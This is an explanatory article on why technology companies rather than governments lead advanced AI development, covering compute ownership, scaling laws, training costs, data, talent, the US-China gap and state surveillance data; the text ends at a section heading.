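# Technology Companies and Governments as the Leading Developers of Advanced AI, and Their Incentives

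## Who leads in large-scale machine learning

A few technology companies build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments fund research, buy the products, regulate the companies and control exports of advanced chips, but they train few large models themselves.

Modern AI is built with machine learning, in which developers create software by fitting a model to data instead of writing rules by hand. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train a language model, engineers feed it text, have it guess the next word or fragment of a word, measure how wrong the guess was, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. A training run is one large computation that repeats these steps over trillions of fragments. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model. Running it to answer requests is called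 inference.

Training and inference both use compute, the computing capacity that specialized chips provide. Chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers often count them in H100-equivalents, named after a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, converts chips by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on rated speed, which can differ from speed on real work.

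The other main ingredient is data. The text used to train a language model is an example of "big data", a loose, older term for collections too large for ordinary software to store and search. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the field, reports that leading models have trained on tens of trillions of word fragments in runs of more than 100 days.

A frontier developer trains models at or near the highest current capability. A hyperscaler owns very large data centers and, in most cases, rents out computing, as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle do. Meta usually counts as a hyperscaler, although it has no cloud division. These companies belong to Big Tech, the largest established technology firms. OpenAI and Anthropic are younger and rent most of their compute. Much of the argument over who should lead concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes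 society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and sometimes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

Which company or country leads in large-scale machine learning depends on whether the measure is the quality of the models it trains, the compute it owns, the compute it uses or the data it holds.

### Training the best models

The usual count of notable AI models comes from Epoch AI, and the AI Index breaks it down by sector. It lists 95 models for 2025, of which companies produced 87, or 91.6%. Companies and universities jointly produced five, other organizations two, and academia alone one. The breakdown has no category for governments. OpenAI had the most models with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

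Epoch's staff pick the models by hand. A model can qualify if it advances the state of the art, has historical significance or is highly cited, and the AI Index warns that the result is not a census. Epoch also keeps adding older models, so the totals for past years change between editions. A classified model in a military laboratory would not appear, since nobody outside could judge it against the criteria. The count also gives a small variant of an existing model the same weight as the best system in the world. Neither limitation seems likely to reverse a margin of 87 to one, but the count is better evidence about which sector leads than about which company does.

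The Epoch Capabilities Index measures the capability of AI models by combining results from many tests into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, passing the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The order near the top is less certain than it looks from single scores. Epoch gave Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A single release can also change which company is first, as happened when Fable 5.1's successor overtook Astra. For years, though, the leader has always been a company rather than a government.

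### Owning compute

A different set of firms leads in ownership of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put its holding at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these came from chips Google designed itself (range 3.1 to 4.5 million).

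Epoch starts with the revenue that chip sellers report, then divides the chips among buyers using company filings, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It runs many simulations with varying assumptions and publishes the median. Coverage before 2023 is thin. Sellers book revenue when hardware reaches their immediate customer, often a server assembler, so the estimates count chips weeks or months before they are running in data centers. Epoch also assigns ownership informally, crediting some sites to a technology company even though outside investors own part of them.

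There is no comparable estimate of ownership shares for 2026 yet, but there are newer sales figures. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page shows that shipments of Google-designed chips doubled between the second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about half the computing power Google held in such chips at the end of 2025. Some of the shipments may have gone to Anthropic, which planned to buy a large number of these chips in 2026.

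### Using compute

OpenAI and Anthropic, which made the two highest-scoring models, own few AI chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power five frontier developers could use in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The figures cover research, training and inference.

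| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's range lies inside Google DeepMind's, so its narrow lead in the medians means little. The quality of the evidence also varies by company. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its electrical capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted those figures into chips. For Google and Meta, Epoch had to estimate how each parent company divides its hardware among its AI laboratory, products such as advertising and, at Google, cloud customers. The figure for Anthropic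 relies partly on an internal memo in which OpenAI, a competitor and so not a neutral source, put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were running worldwide at the time if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two. The five developers thus used roughly three-eighths to half of the total. Epoch does not fully break down the rest, but suggests that some of it went to smaller language-model developers, people running open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and work in biology, robotics and video. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, use a large part of Meta's chips and some of Google's.

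The order of the leading developers has probably changed since then. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, calculates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and puts OpenAI's growth at 3x per year. SpaceX develops its own models but has also agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a competitor.

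### The shrinking public share

Governments once owned the largest AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, traces how ownership changed. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of notable models for systems on a single campus that could train large models. They included a system if, when it started operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at that time. They found about 500 such systems for 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones, and classified the owners as companies, public bodies (governments and universities) or mixtures of the two. A private project counted as mixed if a government had paid for more than a quarter of it.

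The public share of total performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The performance of the leading public machines still grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, but that of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and companies also built far more machines. In 2019 the top system was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with about 28,000 chips and a hardware cost of $200 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and a cost of $7 billion. The most expensive government systems, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each.

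These shares are uncertain because they come from a partial sample. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10–20% of all capacity that fits their definition, so adding a single large system can visibly change the result. Coverage is also uneven, with about half of Meta's machines included and none of Apple's. Most of this bias inflates the public share, since governments tend to announce their computers and companies often do not. The true public share in 2025 may well be below 15%. Secret government machines would raise it, and a search of public records cannot rule them out.

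Epoch's sales figures do, however, give a rough upper limit on how much compute a government could be hiding. At the end of 2025, five American companies held 71% of compute and Chinese customers held just over 5%. That left less than a quarter for every other owner in the world, and xAI, CoreWeave and other firms held part of it. A hidden government fleet as large as Google's would need nearly all of that remaining quarter.

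Public bodies can also use machines they don't own by renting from the same clouds that serve OpenAI, so a university that is no longer among the owners may still have some access. Even so, universities now rarely build large models. Pilz and colleagues cite earlier work that found the academic share of large-scale models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

### The United States and China

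Nearly all the leading companies are American or Chinese. The AI Index counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. It assigns a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so a joint project can count for more than one country. But China leads in AI publications, citations and patent grants, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

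RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, while the United States would keep its advantage in total compute. The United States has kept that advantage, but Chinese models had not caught up by November 2026, when American companies held the two highest scores on Epoch's index.

China is ahead in open-weight models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 45 were offered through paid access on the developer's own servers, the most common form of release. Unrestricted open weights came second, and Chinese developers now make the strongest models of that kind. In an Epoch experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 worked backwards from published security fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help and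 for about $1,000 each. It did not manage the same with Chrome. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model, so leading in open weights spreads capability without giving the developer much control over it. The hardware may increasingly be Chinese too. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular open-weight models and starting to train them.

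Estimates of China's share of compute range from 5% to 18%, mostly because they count different things:

- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page follows chips through customs records and finds that 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.
- By number of chips, China's share is about 18%. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker models of chip and to export controls. The report also gives the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 as 78%, so the gap is widening.
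- Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch's ownership estimate. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Smuggling could account for much of the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Since roughly 20 million were sold worldwide, the median would add about three percentage points to China's share, and even the top of the range would leave China far behind.

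Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, illustrates the country's compute gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred the electrical power of the computers inside. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because it had too little cooling for modern AI servers. In the other two, they looked for signs of operation, such as water vapor above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans. They then used Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay, to judge which chips would have filled the racks.

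The Huawei Horinger data center has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, and the top of the range is about an eighth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

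Of the Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed in depth, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that China had three of the more than 60 very large AI data centers that Epoch listed in July 2026 as running or under construction. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch's projection for Horinger implies that each of these chips is equivalent to about half an H100, which would make the new cluster roughly the size of Horinger today.

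China's computing infrastructure is opaque, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat figures for verified Chinese clusters as lower bounds. Chip supply provides a check on these figures, since undiscovered data centers also need chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The tightest constraint on Chinese chip production is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have a 73-fold advantage in usable supply in 2026, falling to 11-fold by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

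### Holding data

Data is the hardest of the four to rank. It has no common unit, as computing power has in the H100, because a trillion words of web text and a million hospital records are useful for different things. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer publish the sizes of their training sets. Even when the amount of data is known, it can be a misleading measure. The AI Index cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model that matched the far larger Grok 4 on several tests. Its developers relied on selecting data carefully and removing duplicates.

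Much of the text used to train today's language models came from the public web, where any well-funded developer could collect it. Some leading researchers say the high-quality text has already run out, and Epoch projects that, under certain assumptions, the public supply as a whole will run out between 2026 and 2032. AI-generated text has not so far proved a full substitute in the main phase of training. If public text runs short, private data will matter more. Google and Meta are in a strong position because they have years of records of what their users search for, watch and click on.

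Governments hold records that no company can simply gather, such as tax returns, census answers, court files and, in many countries, the medical histories of whole populations. They can also compel people to supply this information. Governments may well lead in data, but companies have the chips and engineers that are also needed to build a frontier model.

Companies therefore lead in building models and in the compute behind them, while governments lead in certain kinds of data and in legal power. That legal power already affects the rankings. US export controls are a large part of why China, which has the second-most notable models in the world, has only about a tenth of the compute.

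## Why large-scale training favors large companies

Training a leading model takes compute, data, skilled people and capital, and large companies have an advantage in all four. The advantage in compute matters most, because extra compute improves models in a predictable way.

### How scale improves models

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how much language models improve with scale. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. The loss followed a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 11%, as long as the developer also chose a suitable model size.

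Each further 11% cut in loss therefore costs ten times as much as the last, which favors developers that can afford it. The regularity of this trend also makes a large purchase of chips less risky, because a developer can train a series of small models and extrapolate from them to estimate the loss of a far larger model before paying for it.

Researchers measure a model's size by its number of weights, or parameters, and measure its training text in fragments called tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for more parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, corrected that advice. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters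 and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and less than a quarter as much training text.

Developers now often go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run for millions of users. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 2,000 per parameter. Developers also put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In September 2024 OpenAI used this method for o1, an early "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering. The 2020 and 2022 curves don't cover reinforcement learning or these longer answers. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index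 has risen by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason.

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. But size alone is a poor guide to quality. xAI gave Grok 4 more initial training data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

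### What a training run costs

The compute for a training run, measured in operations, is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations.

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, makes a good example because Meta published the details. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

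6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

An H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion of these operations per second, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. At that speed, the run would take 10.6 million chip-hours. But chips sit idle while data moves between them, and Meta reported reaching about 40% of the peak rate, which raises the estimate to 27 million. Meta's total was 30.8 million chip-hours, or about 80 days on 16,000 chips. Restarts after hardware failures and later stages of training probably explain why the total was higher than the estimate.

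*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At that price, Meta's 30.8 million chip-hours would cost between $46 million and $93 million. OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 could supply that many chip-hours in about 18 hours.

The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 13 times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Scaling up Llama's chip-hours in proportion gives a cost of roughly $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. The true cost could be higher, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, or lower, because xAI owned many of its chips. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Grok 4 came out in 2025, so costs may have reached that level early.

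Other developers have probably completed larger training runs since. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run passed 10²⁷ operations in 2026. When a developer releases too little information to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI has to infer it from the model's test scores.

The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. For two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange, they estimate shares of 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million, and 22.6% at MiniMax, which spent $141 million, though the MiniMax figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for a single video model. All three companies spent most of the money on other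 work, including experiments, AI-generated training data and models they never released.

Those experiments favor large companies at least as much as the final run does. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has said that a developer needs to be sure of its method before committing to a long run, and more compute allows it to test more methods at realistic scale. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates how many runs of that size the largest site could complete in a month. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and a company with such a data center, unlike a university, can now use a run of that size as an experiment.

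### High fixed costs and short-lived models

A developer pays for training once, whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. If a model costs $1 billion to develop, that comes to $100 per user with ten million users and $1 per user with a billion. Each extra user adds inference costs, which are far higher than the cost of serving one more user of ordinary software, and reasoning models have raised them by generating much more text per answer. But fixed costs are still large. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of Anthropic's finances that the company spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so about 60% of its compute bill did not depend directly on how much customers used its models.

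Most of the money is also needed up front. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, compared with $0.9 billion a year to operate it, and construction takes about two years. Big Tech can pay for much of this from its advertising, cloud computing and software profits. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' expected AI capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. But even these companies are reaching the limit of what their operations can fund. In June 2026, Epoch projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

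Serving many customers helps a company keep its chips busy. Customer demand rises and falls during the day, and Anthropic reportedly schedules its training around the peaks to reduce costs. Companies that only train models, or only serve other developers' models, cannot balance the two workloads in this way.

The investment has to pay for itself quickly because a model's advantage does not last. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a record was set, by 66% a quarter, so six months later the same performance cost about 12% of the original price. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents to 0.04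 cents per question in under 18 months. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology remove it.

Test scores are an imperfect proxy for what customers buy, and a different method shows prices falling much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected list prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted price fell by about 52% a year, while the list price of any one model fell by only about 10%. Sellers thus seem to offer better value mostly by releasing new models, not by cutting the prices of old ones, so an old model can lose its customers without becoming much cheaper. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens. Customers may therefore keep spending as much as before, but a developer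 has to keep releasing new models to earn that money.

Because a model loses value quickly, companies with existing products have an advantage. Google can put a new model into its search engine and office software on the day of release, and Meta can offer one to the roughly four billion people who use its services each month. A newcomer has to find customers while its model is losing value. *Capital and Industry*, an investor's 2025 essay from the newsletter East Wind, describes the result as a loop in which strong models bring revenue, revenue attracts investors, and their money buys the chips and researchers for the next strong model. The loop can break, since a company whose next model disappoints may have little time to recover before its current one goes out of date.

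### Whether private data is decisive

It is reasonable to expect the companies with the most data to win in recommender systems and advertising, which depend mainly on records of what people click on. The evidence that data gives companies such an advantage in general language models is weaker, and it differs by the kind of data.

Any well-funded developer can collect public web text, so private ownership explains little of large companies' advantage in this kind of data. Cleaning the text does take skill and compute. Stanford HAI cites research in which training on a carefully chosen part of a collection often worked better than training on all of it, so a developer can gain by choosing public text well, even if it owns no private text.

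**Licensed data.** Developers have begun to pay for material that others cannot freely copy. The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to let Amazon train on its content, and Meta reportedly held similar talks with news organizations. These deals favor companies with cash. They show that buyers expect some benefit, but not how much, because a license may also protect the buyer from a lawsuit. A publisher can also usually sell the same archive to several developers, in which case none of them gains a lead.

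Users' conversations with chatbots are the best candidate for a lasting data advantage, because they show what people want and where the model fails, and competitors cannot buy them on the open market. In 2025 Anthropic began asking its consumer users to let it train on their chats, so it evidently thought they were useful. But there are few public measurements of the gain, and model rankings are evidence against such an advantage. Google and Meta have far more records of human behavior than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest-scoring models. DeepSeek and xAI also came close to the frontier before they had many users of their own models, although xAI could draw on posts from the social network X.

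Synthetic text, which AI models generate, cannot yet replace human text in pre-training, the first and broadest phase of training. Mixing the two can make pre-training five to ten times faster, according to studies reviewed by Stanford HAI, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or had narrow tasks. Synthetic data works better in post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. In mathematics and programming, for example, a model can generate thousands of attempts and a program can keep the ones that pass a check. Producing data this way takes computing power, so it helps the companies with the most chips. Synthetic data also helps developers that are behind, because they can train on a stronger model's output, sometimes in violation of its developer's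 terms.

Private data therefore looks useful but not decisive for general models. The rankings are only indirect evidence, since Google and Meta may not have made full use of their data, and privacy law limits what they can use. Private data could still be decisive in narrower fields. A company with exclusive access to a large set of medical records might build the best diagnostic model without being near the frontier in anything else.

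### The move of researchers to companies

Skilled people are scarce in a different way from chips, because much of what they know comes from practice. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of concentrated power in technology, wrote in 2023 that getting the most out of scarce hardware takes very specialized knowledge, much of it unwritten. People mostly learn this by working on large training runs, nearly all of which now take place inside companies.

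*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) documents a shift in AI research from universities to industry. About 21% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2004 and about 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The number of AI faculty whom companies hired away from universities had grown eightfold since 2006. According to the 2024 AI Index, 71% of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities entered industry in 2022, so the proportion seems to have leveled off.

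University output has fallen further behind since then. Stanford HAI credits Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities, with 26 notable models each from 2014 to 2025. OpenAI released 19 in 2025 alone.

High pay for researchers makes more sense for a large company than for a small one. In Epoch's 2024 cost estimates for models such as GPT-4, research staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs, and in 2025 Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A researcher who finds a way to train models with 10% less compute saves $1 million for a laboratory that spends $10 million on training, and about $400 million for one that spends about $4 billion, as Anthropic did in 2025.

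Large companies also have more access to compute. At the time of the AI Now Institute's report, the largest academic model had used 1% as much compute as the largest industrial one. Researchers who want to study how frontier models behave during training have to work at an organization that is training one.

The shift also affects which ideas researchers pursue. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has described a "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the chips already on sale. The AI Now Institute notes that cloud companies profit when AI needs more computing. That gives them a reason to favor large models, but the gains from scale are real. Companies that sell no cloud computing, including OpenAI, also built larger models, and their models improved. It is harder to judge whether a cheaper approach would have worked if universities had had the money to try it.

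People are still the input a large company can most easily lose, because they can leave. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and several of OpenAI's early researchers came from Google.

### Start-ups, DeepSeek and small models

Two start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, make the highest-scoring models despite the advantages of size, partly because of timing. OpenAI began in 2015, when a laboratory could reach the frontier cheaply. Even in 2020, the final training run of GPT-3 cost only an estimated $0.5 million to $4.6 million. As costs rose, both companies used their early technical lead to attract customers and investors. OpenAI added a for-profit arm because it needed compute and was short of cash, and Microsoft later invested $10 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion.

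A company starting now would find it harder to catch up. *Capital and Industry* predicted in 2025 that investors would not back another credible challenger. A reader commented below the essay that even a brilliant new method might not help, because turning money into working data centers takes one to two years, while established developers can copy a method within months and apply it with far more compute. Reasoning models spread this way. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1, and the other leading developers soon had their own.

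New or unprofitable companies can also train at this scale if they gather enough capital. xAI started in 2023 and had the world's largest AI supercomputer by March 2025, largely because of Elon Musk's wealth and connections. Epoch concluded from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of financing probably won't be the first thing to slow the growth of frontier compute. However, start-ups usually rent their chips, so much of their capital goes to Big Tech.

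DeepSeek poses a more serious problem, because it seemed to build a competitive model without the capital. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, roughly matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. At about six operations per active parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million.

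That figure covers only the final training of V3, and DeepSeek's report explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments. If final runs made up the same share of spending as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek's research compute would have cost $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that DeepSeek spent little by American standards even when earlier research and experiments are counted.

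Following is also easier than leading, because a follower can learn from publications and rumors which ideas work, study the leader's outputs or train on them, and skip many failed experiments. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this by checking whether followers spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs, as a company that skips experiments should. MiniMax fit that prediction but Z.ai did not, so Denain and Wu called the evidence inconclusive.

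Efficient methods usually spread beyond the company that finds them. DeepSeek published its methods, so a developer with a hundred times the compute can use them too. DeepSeek's own planned cluster in Inner Mongolia suggests that it does not see efficiency as a replacement for scale. But its success did weaken the reward for being first. If a follower can offer similar performance within a year for a fraction of the cost, the leader has little time to earn back its investment. Returns to scale may therefore be stronger in capability than in profit.

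Small, carefully trained models raise a similar question. OLMo 3.1 Think, which the AI Index compares with Grok 4, comes from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI and has 32 billion parameters, against about 3 trillion in Grok 4. Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on tests including AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students. That seems generous, because its own chart shows OLMo 3 scoring 78.1% and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%, which means OLMo got about three times as many answers wrong.

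AIME is also a favorable test for a small model. Its problems are short and have answers that a program can check, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning. Scores on it are weak evidence of how much a model knows or whether it can finish a task that takes days. OLMo's developers showed that a nonprofit can build a model good enough for many users to run on their own hardware, but larger companies can take the same care with their data and train a much larger model on it.

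## What governments contribute and control

Governments own a shrinking share of the largest AI supercomputers, but companies still depend on them. Governments pay for early research, buy commercial models, build some supercomputers of their own and hold records that no company can collect. They also decide who can get chips, electricity and export licenses.

### The data states hold

Governments collect much of their data through ordinary public work. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), US agencies plan to apply AI to more than 150 petabytes (150 million gigabytes) of data from NASA's telescopes and spacecraft, and to the health and genetic records of military veterans. Such data could improve models of disease or space weather, but it contains little of the varied prose that chatbots learn from.

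Intelligence agencies collect a different kind of data. The best-documented case is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. In June 2013 The Guardian and The Washington Post began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. One was a secret court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls. The records included phone numbers and the times and durations of calls, but not what people said. The NSA had been collecting American phone records in bulk since 2001, at first on the president's authority and from 2006 under court orders.

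Other documents described PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and files from nine internet services, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Early reports suggested that the agency could access the companies' servers directly, which the companies denied. An official review later found that the government sent the companies identifiers, such as email addresses, and required them to supply the matching messages. The targets had to be foreigners abroad, but the NSA also received messages that Americans sent them. In October 2013 The Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centers.

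Analysts used the phone records for "contact chaining". They started with a number they suspected of links to terrorism, listed every number that had been in contact with it, and then did the same for each new number, up to two more times. If each phone has 75 contacts that are new to the search, the third step alone reaches 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 numbers.

The agency also tried machine learning. A leaked presentation from 2012 describes a program called SKYNET, which scored about 55 million phone users in Pakistan by how closely their calls and movements resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. Its developers had only seven known couriers as examples. The highest score went to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera bureau chief whose work included interviewing militants. The NSA already had plenty of records, and collecting more would not have given it more confirmed examples.

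The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the phone program in 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and a majority of its members concluded that the program had no sound legal basis. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not authorize the program, and Congress banned bulk collection the next month. A narrower program replaced it, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested parts of them. The replacement cost about $100 million over four years, and only two of the resulting reports gave the FBI information it did not already have. The NSA shut the replacement down in 2019. In 2020 another appeals court held that the original program had violated the surveillance statute and might have been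 unconstitutional.

The board judged PRISM more favorably, finding its core lawful and valuable. Later criticism has focused on how agencies search the messages they collect. A surveillance court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York found that the FBI had violated the Constitution by searching the collection for a US resident's messages without a warrant.

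This material has fewer uses in AI than its volume suggests. Much of it came from companies that already held their own share of the data. The rules on keeping and searching it would also make it harder to train a model on it. Intercepts seem better suited to finding people and networks than to building a general language model.

China's government has fewer legal restraints on collecting data, and it has shared some of its data with companies. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial-recognition firms that won police contracts. Firms with contracts in places with many surveillance cameras, where they could train on more video, went on to release more commercial software than firms with contracts in places with few cameras. This is good evidence that state data can help a company when the state holds the kind of data its product needs. Police video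 would help much less with a language model such as DeepSeek's.

### Paying for research

Public money mattered most before AI was profitable. American military and science agencies paid for much of the early research. CIFAR, a Canadian institute with government funding, supported work on neural networks in the 2000s, when few companies took them seriously.

Private investment in AI is now far larger than government funding. Quartz, summarizing the 2026 AI Index, puts it at $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025. Governments still pay for things that investors tend to neglect, such as basic science, and for some projects that officials consider strategic. The CHIPS Act of 2022, for example, set aside $39 billion to bring chip factories to the United States.

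### The Genesis Mission

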